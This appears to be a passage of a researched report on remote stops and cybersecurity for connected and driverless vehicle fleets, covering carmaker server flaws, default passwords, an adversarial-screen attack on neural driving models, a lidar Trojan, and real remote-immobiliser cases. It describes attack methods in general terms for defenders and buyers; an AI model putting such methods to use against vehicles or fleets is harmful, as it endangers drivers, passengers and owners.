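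A fleet buyer can test the separation directly by giving a security tester full control of the entertainment unit on a stationary car and asking them to turn the steering wheel or apply the brakes. A maker's diagram of separate networks is weaker evidence, because the Leaf's diagram would also have shown a gateway.

Network separation protects a self-driving car less than an ordinary one. The driving computer has to control the steering, brakes and motor, so the gateway must pass its commands even when an intruder controls that computer. A remote stop command sent over the mobile connection must also pass through the gateway. The safest design accepts only an authenticated "stop" message from that connection. Someone who forged the message could stop the car but not steer it.

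### Through the maker's servers

An attacker who gets into the maker's servers doesn't need a flaw in the car, because the car already obeys commands from those servers. In November 2024 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a weakness that allowed this kind of attack in the staff website for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, the site let outsiders reset an employee's password without proving who they were, and enforced its second login check only in the browser.

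The employee's account gave them access to customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a licence plate, or a surname and postcode, they could find a car and then lock, unlock, start, stop or locate it. They could also see where it had been over the past year, accurate to within 5 metres. With a friend's permission, they added themselves as authorised users of her car and unlocked it, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it, and Curry published the account in January 2025.

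Curry was more troubled by how much access the account gave than by the password reset. An employee in Texas could look up a driver in California without raising an alarm, because such searches were part of the job. A dishonest employee would have had the same access without hacking anything.

Shah and Curry published a second finding on 7 November 2026, about two carmakers they agreed not to name. Both ran customer logins on the same identity software, and its administration console still accepted the default password, "admin". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers could have opened a session for any customer on the affected servers. They tried it on a test account while the car's owner stood beside the vehicle. Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* describes how Shah unlocked the car, started it, stopped the engine and locked it again. The owner's app stayed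 logged in throughout, and the researchers could divert its notifications.

Neither finding let anyone drive a car remotely. "Stop" in these apps usually means switching off the engine of a parked car, and neither account describes stopping a car in traffic. The harms are theft, stalking and stranded drivers. *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, an earlier survey by Curry, listed similar powers over Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura cars, which an attacker could use knowing only the vehicle identification number.

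In the 2026 work, the server could accept a command without the car acting on it, so the researchers refreshed the car's status and asked the owner what had happened. An operator who sends a remote stop order likewise needs confirmation from the vehicle that it is stationary.

Server flaws expose far more vehicles than flaws in a car, but companies can repair server flaws much faster. The two unnamed carmakers fixed theirs about two hours after the report. Volkswagen took 18 months to begin sending its update to hundreds of thousands of cars. PCAutomotive first wrote to Nissan in August 2023. More than a year later, Bosch, whose software ran on the Leaf's entertainment unit, said Nissan had not told it about the flaws. A fleet contract should therefore state how quickly the maker must repair flaws in the vehicle and who must inform its suppliers.

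Over-the-air updates are the most dangerous way to attack cars through a server because they can reach many cars at once and change their driving software. An attacker can't issue an update with a stolen customer login, and would need to get into the system that prepares and signs new software. The maker should keep that system separate from the servers that handle customers' apps.

A certificate is not reliable evidence that the maker has done this. In Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025), David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs a security-testing company, argued that carmakers respond to the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation with a written report and little action. Brumley has a commercial interest in more testing, but a console that still accepts "admin" as its password supports his complaint.

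### The shift towards apps and cloud services

Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Apps, websites and cloud services accounted for 36.2% of them, and software built into the vehicle for 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz. New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that the share for apps and online services was nearly three times that in earlier research. About 45% of the flaws were rated high severity and another 16% critical, compared with 5% critical in an earlier study.

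The figures cover only reported flaws, so they can't show how likely an attacker is to break into a particular car. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* says they also depend on what researchers and companies look for and disclose. A website is easier to examine than a brake computer, which may explain some of the shift. Basu stressed that many of the flaws may not be open to remote attack or give access to the driving controls. According to Sözcü, only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

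The team also scanned 20 open-source projects connected with automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made code that developers reuse. Several carmakers can have the same weakness because they use the same library, much as the two unnamed companies shared one login product. Operators who buy from two makers to spread their risk should ask whether both depend on the same supplier.

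### Through remote assistance

Robotaxis add a channel that ordinary cars lack, because remote staff can influence where the car goes. Senator Markey warned that assistance centres could be seized, and Waymo replied that its agents only give advice.

If the software works as Waymo describes, the reply is a good answer on steering, but it does not rule out other kinds of harm. An intruder at an agent's console could tell a car that a clear road is closed, approve a bad route around an obstacle, or leave requests for help unanswered. If the car still checks for obstacles itself, collisions are less likely than blocked streets and stranded passengers. At Waymo's 2 mph creep, about 0.9 metres per second, a stopped car would move 9 metres in ten seconds, far enough to put it across a tram line or the exit of a fire station.

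Companies whose staff can drive the cars remotely face a greater risk. Tesla reportedly limits remote driving to 10 mph, but at that speed, about 4.5 metres per second, a car could cross a 2-metre pavement in less than half a second.

An assessor should find out whether the agent's console or the car enforces such limits, because an intruder who gets past the console can ignore limits enforced only there but would also have to break into the car to bypass limits enforced by the car. The operator can check by removing the limits from a test console, sending a forbidden command on a closed track, and seeing whether the car refuses it. The operator should also restrict each agent to cars that have asked that agent for help. Subaru's staff website had no comparable restriction, so one stolen staff account gave access to almost every customer's account.

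### Misleading the driving software

An attacker can also change a car's route without breaking into any computer. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a screen on the back of another car to try to lead a self-driving car to a destination of the attacker's choice. They targeted the driving model, the neural network that turns camera images into a path for the car to follow.

The attacker's software prepares a set of patterns in advance, each of which pushes the driving model towards a particular steering angle. The attacker then drives about 12 metres ahead of the target car and displays one on a screen. A rear-facing camera records how the car responds, and the software switches patterns whenever the car strays from the intended path. This feedback is necessary because the car keeps steering back towards its planned route. At a red light the screen goes blank, so the car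 stops normally and its passengers have less reason to notice anything.

The team ran the full attack only in CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested two research driving models on 39 routes with one to three junctions, and each model ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of them. Adding the two models together, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. Some failures occurred because the simulator software crashed. Heavy rain and low sun weakened the attack, though the team tested weather on only one route.

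In the physical test, a small model car drove indoors behind another one that had a phone mounted on its back. The victim's program was directing it straight ahead, but the patterns turned its steering left by an average of 20.5 degrees and right by 13.1 in one setting, and right by 10 in the other. This is good evidence that the patterns still work with a real camera and changing light, but nobody has shown that they can lead a full-sized car through city streets.

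Both driving models also steered mainly by a single front camera. A robotaxi that compares its camera images with lidar data and a detailed map has more information that could contradict the pattern, but Sun and colleagues cite other attacks that deceived cameras and lidar together.

A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image did little to stop the attack. It cut successes from 13 of 14 routes to nine, but in four of the five failures the victim car had already covered 98–99% of the attacker's route. Comparing the car's actual path with its planned one looks more promising. The attack doesn't affect satellite positioning, so the car or the operator's servers can detect that it has missed a turn on a clear road. The mobile connection also still works, so the operator could order the car to stop. The alarm would have to be automatic, since remote assistance staff do not watch each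 car continuously.

### Malware inside a sensor

Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, tested a different attack on real equipment. They placed a Trojan, malware that lies dormant until triggered, inside a lidar and activated it with a coded light signal from a handheld device. The malware could then shut the sensor down, add false objects to its data or delete real ones.

The signal worked from 300 feet (about 90 metres) on a stationary sensor, and on a vehicle passing at up to about 35 mph. It also worked indoors after bouncing off walls and ceilings, so the attacker did not have to aim at the sensor. An attempt through the window of a commercial building failed.

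The researchers then attacked a self-driving tactical vehicle that was running its normal software, from about 100 feet. They demonstrated three results, once each and under supervision:

- **Emergency stop.** The lidar stopped sending data and the vehicle halted, although nothing was in its way.
- **Abandoned mission.** False people appeared across its path. The vehicle tried to get around them and eventually gave up.
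- **Collision.** The malware hid a traffic barrel, and the vehicle drove into it.

The vehicle's cameras worked properly throughout but did not prevent any of these results. Similarly, the Hornet Mini drone's altimeter did not protect it from false GPS signals.

The main uncertainty is how a criminal would get the malware into the lidar. The manufacturer, Ouster, helped the researchers install it in a closed test environment, so the study shows what a compromised sensor can do, but not how easily someone could compromise one. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest a corrupt supplier, a tampered update or a maintenance connection as possible routes. Any of these would take more effort than stealing a password, but one infected version of the software could reach a whole production run. They add that a powerful enough light source could in principle trigger many sensors at once, but they did not test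 this. Their Trojan sometimes went off by accident outdoors, and the same fault might expose a criminal's Trojan early.

Checking the software's digital signature won't catch malware inserted before the maker signed the software. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend protecting the software inside the sensor and having the car verify, while the sensor is running, that the sensor's code is the approved version. This verification is not yet standard for sensors. It would also miss malware in the approved version itself, so a large buyer should also ask for an independent audit of the code.

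An operator would struggle to recognise the emergency stop as an attack because it looks like an ordinary sensor fault. Several cars failing in the same street within a few minutes would be a better clue than anything in one car's records.

### Attacks on whole fleets

As of early December 2026, no criminal takeover of a driverless fleet appears to be publicly known. The closest real attack on record involved ordinary cars. PCA Cyber Security's *Automotive Cybersecurity News Q1 2026* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, attackers compromised a telematics provider, which runs cars' data connections, and owners could no longer unlock or start their vehicles by app. The firm's press release says this stranded hundreds of thousands of owners for up to two weeks, although its headline mentions only thousands of cars.

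Although its scale is uncertain, the case is a useful guide to what a fleet operator should expect. The harm came from the loss of a service the cars needed, and nobody had to steer them. Robotaxis depend on their servers for every booking, so an attack that strands them is more plausible than one that drives them all somewhere.

PCA Cyber Security counted 265 new automotive vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2026 and 345 in the second. High-severity ones rose from 75 to 161, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2*. The firm's definition of high severity covers privacy breaches as well as control of major vehicle functions, so the increase may have little to do with steering or brakes. IT Brief UK reported that the firm, which sells security services to carmakers, argues that automated tools now find vehicle flaws faster than manual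 audits can.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The test involved no vehicles or active defenders, and a set-up error gave the model extra access, but the result suggests that automation is making skilled attacks on company networks much cheaper. Default passwords and unprotected password resets take far less skill to find, so operators should run automated searches for them on their own servers before an attacker does.

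## What remote stops already in use have done, for good and ill

Millions of ordinary vehicles already have some form of remote stop. They are useful mainly as evidence of who ends up able to send the order and what those people do with it. Nearly all of them have a human driver, so they offer little guidance on how a driverless car should stop.

### OnStar and stolen cars

General Motors (GM) runs OnStar, a subscription service that links its cars to a call centre over the mobile network. When a thief takes a subscriber's car, OnStar's advisers can locate it and use Remote Ignition Block to prevent the engine from starting, or Stolen Vehicle Slowdown to gradually slow the car if it is moving. The slowed car drops to idle speed while its brakes and steering keep working, according to OKdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, so the driver can still steer to the roadside.

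The advisers send these commands only on police instructions, after the police have confirmed the case number and the theft, according to OnStar's *Where Do You Think You’re Going, Car Thieves?* The police can request a slowdown only if conditions are safe, according to *Remote Ignition Block and Stolen Vehicle Slowdown*. GM's *Stolen Vehicle Assistance* says that GM gives the car's location only to the police, even if the owner asks for it. This discourages owners from confronting thieves and makes a false theft report less useful to someone hunting for a former partner.

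OnStar remotely slowed nearly 250 stolen vehicles in five years, and by 2013 it was slowing five to seven a month, Automotive Fleet reported. Over 17 years it had also located more than 59,000 stolen vehicles, according to *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (2013). That averages about 290 a month, nearly 50 times the 2013 rate of slowdowns. An operator who can find a stolen vehicle and send the police to it may seldom need to stop it on the road.

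These figures are old, come from the company that sells the service, and don't show how many crashes the slowdowns prevented. Even so, OnStar is the best example here of a remote stop with an outside check on its use. But a written procedure restrains only the staff who follow it. A buyer of a similar service should ask whether the software blocks a slowdown without a police case number, and how many cars one adviser can slow in an hour.

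### Tractors taken from Ukraine

In spring 2022, Russian troops reportedly took 27 machines worth almost $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They shipped some of them about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, but the machines would not start because someone had locked them remotely. The machines' GPS units showed where they had gone, and Mezha reported that they were on a farm near Grozny.

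The story comes from a CNN report, which CTV News also carried, and its only source is a Ukrainian businessman whom DW describes as unnamed. Accounts disagree about who sent the lock command. Farm Equipment credits the dealer, while LADbible's *John Deere Remotely Deactivates Tractors Stolen by Russian Army* (2022) credits the manufacturer. The difference matters because the dealer would have been locking its own stock, whereas John Deere would have been using a power that it may also hold over machines its customers have paid for. The public record lacks a safeguard in the form of a clear rule about who may lock a machine and who must approve it.

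The lock kept the thieves from using the machines, but Agrotek had no way to retrieve them, even though it could see where they were. CNN's source said the thieves were trying to break the digital locks. An immobiliser delays a thief, so it is most useful where the police can reach the vehicle before the thief gets past the lock.

### A former colleague's password

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, used a web-based system called Webtech Plus on the cars of customers who fell behind on their payments. Staff could sound a car's horn as a reminder or prevent the car from starting, so they didn't have to send someone to repossess it.

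In early 2010, more than 100 customers of a car dealership found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. Some had to call tow trucks and missed work, according to CBS News' *Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?*. Police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had dismissed, and accused him of disabling the cars remotely with a former colleague's password. Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* notes that the dealership had closed the man's own account when he left. This standard precaution did not block logins with a colleague's password.

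The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) adds that the initial explanation was a system failure, and that the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. A second login check would probably have kept the intruder out, and if it had not, a limit on how many cars one account could disable would have contained the damage. A dealership rarely needs to immobilise dozens of cars in a day, so pausing the account after five, until a manager approved more, would hardly have inconvenienced honest staff.

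### Trackers with a default password

In 2019 a hacker known as L&M broke into more than 7,000 accounts on iTrack and more than 20,000 on ProTrack, two apps that companies use to track vehicles by GPS. Both apps gave every new customer the password "123456". According to Vice's *Hacker Finds He Can Remotely Kill Car Engines*, L&M wrote a program that tried this password on a long list of usernames, and could then track vehicles in countries including South Africa, Morocco, India and the Philippines.

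Some of the trackers could also switch off the engine. Concox, which made some of them, told Vice that customers could do this when a vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 20 km/h. A South African company that used ProTrack said this worked only if a technician had enabled it during installation. L&M claimed to be able to stop hundreds of thousands of vehicles, but never stopped one. The evidence supports access to about 27,000 accounts, and nobody has established how many of the vehicles had the engine cut-off.

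Woods warned in *Remote kill switches meant to secure cars could create new risks* that most such products share a design that could give attackers almost free access to the engine, brakes and steering. The ProTrack case supports a narrower worry, that an intruder could cut the engine at low speed. If the tracker itself enforces the 20 km/h limit, an intruder could not cut the engine at motorway speed. That is a valuable safeguard, but a slow-moving car could still stall on a level crossing.

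The apps should have made each customer choose a new password and blocked anyone who tried thousands of accounts in a row. ProTrack denied that the break-in had happened. It prompted customers to change their passwords but did not at first force them to.

### An anti-theft device that helps thieves

Since 2017, many dealers in southern California have fitted their cars with KARR, a small device under the dashboard that connects to a phone app by Bluetooth. The dealers use it to keep track of their stock and deter theft, then offer it to the buyer as a paid extra. The device can lock and unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the headlights and keep a parked car from starting.

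In 2026, computer scientists found that an attacker within about five yards could use the KARR anti-theft device to unlock or immobilise any of at least 2.2 million cars, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. All KARR devices share one secret key, so working it out gave the researchers access to every device. Unlocking a car is more useful to a thief than immobilising it, because a thief who gets inside can start the engine with tools that locksmiths use.

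The device stays active even if the buyer declines to pay for it, so people can own a car with a remote stop they never bought. Some of these cars have been resold as far away as Japan. The researchers told the maker, Acrisure, about the flaw in January 2025, but it did not release corrected software until 20 July 2026. The flaw is hard to repair because each owner has to install the software through the KARR app, and owners may not know they have the device. Removing the device requires opening the dashboard and cutting wires that run to the ignition.

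The fault lies in KARR's design and could have been avoided while still using Bluetooth. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, examined six products and found critical flaws in three (KARR, CarLink and Rockledge) but robust security in the other three. They recommend that a new phone should work only after someone presses a button inside the car, which would stop a stranger outside from connecting one. KARR should also have given each device its own key, and dealers should have switched the device off when a buyer declined it.

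### Rickshaws switched off by phone

A maintenance function can also become a remote stop by accident. Many of India's e-rickshaws, which are small electric passenger vehicles, run on lithium batteries. Electronics in each battery monitor its temperature and charge, and some send the readings to a phone app by Bluetooth. Autocar Professional's *Viral Bluetooth App Sparks E-Rickshaw Cybersecurity Concerns* explains that, depending on the battery's design, the app may also be able to switch off the battery's output.

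In mid-2026, videos spread of pranksters using a Chinese app called BAT-BMS to connect to moving e-rickshaws and cut their power, according to Outlook Business' *MeitY Examines Chinese App after Videos Show E-Rickshaws Remotely Switched Off*. Commercial Vehicle wrote that the batteries reportedly lacked adequate checks on who was connecting, so anyone nearby with the app could control them. Autocar Professional had not verified the demonstrations or established how many vehicles were vulnerable. If the videos are genuine, this fault is more dangerous than the one in Texas, because a vehicle that loses power in traffic can cause a crash.

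IANS's *How BAT-BMS, similar apps can remotely stop some e-rickshaws* (2026) reported that the Indian government had told Google and Apple to remove three such apps from their stores. The number later rose to seven, according to Autocar Professional's *Govt’s EV App Block Puts Spotlight On Vehicle Cybersecurity*. Removing the apps probably discourages casual pranksters, but the batteries are as vulnerable as before. People who have already installed an app can keep using it, and a programmer could write another that sends the same commands. The lasting remedy is a battery that accepts commands only from its owner's phone and never cuts power while the vehicle is moving unless it detects a dangerous fault.

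### A Chinese bus inside a Norwegian mountain

In the cases from Austin to India, a stranger or former employee gained a power meant for someone else. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, was concerned about a power that a manufacturer holds by design. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) describes how Ruter took two electric buses into a disused mine west of Oslo in 2025. One was a new bus from Yutong of China, the world's largest maker of electric buses, and the other was a three-year-old bus from VDL of the Netherlands. The rock blocked external signals, so the testers could study each bus's communications without interference.

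The testers examined whether anyone could spy through the buses' cameras or a supplier could interfere with the buses through its digital access. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection. The Yutong could receive over-the-air updates, unlike the VDL. Yutong also had mobile access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found security flaws in an update platform used by Yutong and other companies, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

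Ruter did not report that anyone had shut down a bus this way, and Thubron notes in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter gave no evidence that Yutong had ever tried to. Nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Some of the coverage went much further than the findings, including a social media post that said Yutong could "remotely detonate its buses", a claim that Ruter's published account does not support.

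The test is also weak evidence about Chinese buses in particular. It covered one bus from each maker, and the European one was three years older. A new European bus with over-the-air updates might have a similar connection. Ruter stressed that its findings applied to connected vehicles in general, according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*.

Yutong called remote interference "technically impossible". RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026) summarises the company's reply, which was that the update system has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Yutong added that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that it encrypts European data and stores it in Frankfurt.

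Much of this is compatible with Ruter's findings, which did not include remote control of the steering or brakes. The main conflict is over power, because a bus cannot drive without its battery supply. According to OKdiario, Ruter showed Yutong the report before publishing it and said the company's comments did not change the main technical findings. Ruter examined the bus, so its account of the connection is the stronger evidence, though it would be stronger if the testers had used that connection to switch the bus off. A buyer should test whether the bus itself requires the operator's approval or only Yutong's servers do.

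The bus lacked the safeguard of local control over what the manufacturer could send. Ruter found only one route from outside to the critical systems, which makes the bus fairly easy to isolate. It is developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates first. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) point out in *Et SIM-kort fra eller til løser ikke sikkerhetsutfordringen* that manufacturers encrypt their updates, so inspection may reveal less than Ruter hopes.

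Removing the SIM card may not be enough to block remote access to a bus, though many people believe it is, because the bus may have other connections, such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a second SIM built into a chip. Ruter's team never demonstrated that removing the card works. It only suggested isolating the communication unit that holds the card, and further tests were due in autumn 2026. Some Finnish operators have disconnected their Yutong buses from the network, but MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that this disables remote diagnostics and may affect repairs under warranty.

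### The British and Danish reviews

Britain opened its own inquiry in November 2025. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, wrote that the inquiry ended on 3 January 2026 and agreed that remote disabling was technically possible. The end date appears to be wrong, because the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament on 11 March that officials were still investigating (Lightwood (2026), in *Buses*).

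The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave the outcome in a letter of 22 May. Yutong had made about 600 of England's 30,000 buses, and Alexander considered the risk under control, mainly because staff install updates for these buses in a garage and not remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). That is reassuring about normal practice, but it does not establish that the buses' power systems cannot be reached over a mobile network, which is what Ruter's test examined.

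Movia, the Copenhagen area's transport company, hired the accounting firm EY to assess electric buses from seven makers. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Chinese buses were generally less secure than others. Yutong has cited its high marks in this review. However, EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, so a high mark shows only that a maker's paperwork is in order.

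Neither review refutes Ruter's findings, since neither appears to have repeated its test. EY still gives sensible advice, which is that contracts should require bus makers to disclose their remote access and report security incidents quickly, and should ensure that operators can disconnect functions in a crisis. Movia plans to include such terms in its contracts. Norway's government has gone further and proposed limits on buying buses from countries with which it has no security agreement.

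A buyer can also ask for a bus without the connection. Singapore's transport authority says its 20 existing Yutong buses cannot receive over-the-air updates, and that authorised staff update the software on site by cable. The government relied partly on manufacturers' statements for its assurance, and had independent assessments under way in January 2026.

### Porsches that would not start in Russia

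In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsche owners in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities could not use their cars. Some reported that the engine had suddenly shut down. Owners and dealers traced the fault to the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-fitted security module with a satellite link, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Rolf, Russia's largest dealer group, said the cars had lost their connection to the module. Some drivers got their cars working again by disabling or restarting the module.

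The cause of the lost connection remains unexplained. A Rolf representative said it was "possible this was done deliberately", but no evidence of that has emerged. Porsche denies any involvement, according to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*. The most plausible explanation for the cars being disabled is that the module treated the lost signal as jamming by a thief and triggered the immobiliser, as Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* describes.

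If that is right, the cars stopped because a signal they expected did not arrive, and nobody had to send a stop order. A permission lease has the same weakness. The cars lacked a way to tell the jamming of one car from a regional outage, or at least a grace period and a way for the owner to prove ownership and restart the car on the spot. An immobiliser that blocks the engine when it loses its signal also lets anyone with a jammer disable the car.

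### What the record can and cannot support

The alarming numbers in these cases mostly count vehicles that someone could have stopped, such as the 2.2 million cars with KARR, those on the 27,000 tracker accounts, and the Yutong buses. The vehicles known to have stopped against their owners' wishes number just over 100 in Texas and some hundreds in Russia, plus an unknown number of rickshaws. None of these cases involved city-wide paralysis, so a forecast of it has to rest on what a system would allow.

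Most of the abuse needed little skill. The Texas intruder allegedly knew a password, L&M guessed one, and the rickshaw pranksters apparently didn't need one. Breaking KARR took expert work, but a single break worked on all the cars. A fleet operator will therefore get more protection from unique keys, a second login check and a cap on orders per account than from stronger encryption on a system that lacks them.

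The risk was greatest where the control could affect a moving vehicle. The rickshaws and some of the Porsches reportedly lost power while running, though a driver was there to steer. The robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in the road with no driver to move them.

Failures are over-represented in this record. Texas Auto Center had presumably disabled cars over unpaid instalments many times before 2010 without drawing international coverage. Fleet managers who recover stolen vans have no reason to tell a newspaper, and the figures on OnStar's recoveries come mainly from the company's own publicity.

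Some abuse probably also goes unnoticed. Even when more than 100 cars were affected in Austin, the first explanation was a system failure. An insider who disabled a single car could easily blame a flat battery.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how many remote stops do harm for each one that helps. To judge its own system, an operator needs a log of every stop order that records who sent it, why, and whether the vehicle obeyed. Before buying a system, it should ask the supplier for the same information from existing customers.

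## Deciding whether a fleet should have a remote stop

An operator deciding whether to have a remote stop has to estimate, for its own fleet, how much damage by hijacked vehicles the stop would prevent and how much harm it would do. The harm is mainly the damage that could result if the stop were triggered by mistake or someone misused it.

### The case for having one

A hijacked vehicle can do harm until something stops it, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres every minute. An empty robotaxi has nobody aboard who could try to brake, as the driver of an ordinary car could.

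Thorvaldsen (2026), in *Robotaxis are coming to London*, feared that a hacker might seize a whole fleet and use it to attack people, as terrorists have done with single cars in European cities. He runs Qbee, a company that manages connected devices, so he has a commercial interest in raising this concern. He recommends constant monitoring and regular stress-testing, but neither would stop a car once an attack had begun.

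The security site WeLiveSecurity lists some less spectacular crimes that hijackers could commit, such as diverting a driverless truck to steal its cargo, or using robotaxis to block the police on their way to a bank robbery. A remote stop might save the cargo, but it would do little to clear the road, because a stopped car still blocks it. The site also lists ransom, which a badly protected remote stop would make easier.

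### Zittrain's proposal for exported weapons

A remote stop could also prevent people who capture weapons from using them against their former owners. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard made this argument in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (Scientific American, 2014).

That summer the insurgent group ISIS had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft guns. ISIS then used the weapons to take the Mosul Dam from outgunned Kurdish forces. The United States responded with air strikes and sent the Kurds more arms, partly to counter the American-supplied weapons ISIS had captured. Zittrain argued that a remote switch could have let the Iraqi government disable the captured equipment.

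He pointed out that consumer goods already had such switches, and that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple let owners lock a stolen phone remotely. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone thief usually wants to sell the phone and few people will buy a locked one, whereas an army that captures a tank wants to use it and may have months and a workshop to defeat the lock.

Zittrain then considered that a switch might fail when its owner needed it or, worse, that an enemy might trigger it in battle. Tanks start without a key for a similar reason, because a crew could easily lose the key on a battlefield. He therefore preferred giving each weapon a permission to operate that expires unless renewed, which satellites would normally do automatically. In Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* (2014), Zittrain, who called himself a sceptic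 of kill switches, suggested renewing the permission about every six months, with the option of entering the code by hand.

The renewal interval determines how soon captured tanks stop working. ISIS took Mosul in June and the dam in August. If the tanks' expiry dates had been spread evenly over six months, only about a third of the tanks would have stopped working by August. Monthly renewal would have disabled all of them by then, but an Iraqi unit that couldn't receive its codes would also have lost the use of its tanks within a month.

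Zittrain thought it simplest to let the army that received the weapons control the switch. If the supplying government controlled it, weapons would become a service rather than a product, and he expected many buyers to buy elsewhere. The most radical option was to give control to the United Nations Security Council, where vetoes would usually prevent the switch's use. He also warned that suppliers might export more weapons because they trusted the switch, which would make matters worse if it proved easy to bypass.

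### Objections and Zittrain's answers

*Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014), a post on Schneier's security blog, linked to the article, and most of the readers who commented disliked the idea. They were largely anonymous, so their comments can't be treated as expert opinion, but several of their arguments are sound.

One objection was that anyone who holds a weapon for long enough can remove the switch, so the switch might work only once, as a surprise. Zittrain largely accepted this in the Popular Science interview *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* He said no safeguard was foolproof and the useful measure was how much time and effort it took to break the lock. This is a good answer where a delay has value. For example, a lock that held for three months would have kept the tanks out of the fight for the dam.

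Readers also expected enemies to try to exploit the switch. An enemy might bribe an insider or hack a contractor to learn how to forge the stop order, then disable every weapon of that type at once. The shared key in KARR's anti-theft devices created the same danger. Zittrain overstated the safety of an expiry system when he answered that a hacker who broke it could only keep a weapon working for longer. An enemy who blocked the renewals could disarm a weapon once its date had passed, and one who disabled the system that issues them could eventually disarm an army.

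Another reader asked which country would buy weapons that the United States could disarm whenever it wanted. Zittrain replied that buyers might already suspect secret switches, and that with a disclosed switch they would at least know the terms. Disclosure helps, but buyers still can't know how a future government will use the switch.

### The F-35 dispute

Buyers' distrust became a diplomatic problem in March 2025. After President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European news outlets raised the possibility that the United States could remotely disable its allies' F-35s. The F-35 is an American fighter jet with 19 international partners or customers. It has a pilot on board, but its buyers faced much the same question as a company that buys connected vehicles from a foreign maker.

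Officials denied that the jets could be disabled remotely. The head of Belgium's armed forces said he had no indication that it was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, according to UK Defence Journal. The American office that runs the programme said "There is no kill switch", as Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reported. Outsiders can't check the software because it is secret, but nobody has produced evidence that a switch exists.

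The denials did not remove the worry, because the United States could ground the jets without a switch. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that many electronic units are sealed, and that foreign air forces must send them to designated facilities for repair. The files that help a pilot avoid enemy air defences depend on work in American laboratories. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that jets without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. Without American spare parts and maintenance staff, the jets would not fly for long.

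In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had paid for. Only Israel has negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside the American-run network, using its own software and doing its own major maintenance, and it still needs spare parts from abroad.

Other buyers have looked for ways to reduce their dependence. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, according to TWZ. Canada received its first two jets in October 2026 and had committed money for at least 16, but was still reviewing its plan to buy 88, according to CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). The review also covers industrial benefits and began during a trade war, so it is weak evidence that the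 rumour reduced US sales.

It's more useful for a fleet buyer to ask how long the vehicles would keep working if the supplier withdrew updates, spare parts, maps and server access than to ask only whether they have a kill switch. The supplier may truthfully answer "no" to the second question even if the vehicles depend on its continued support.

### A speed limit on Ukraine's drones

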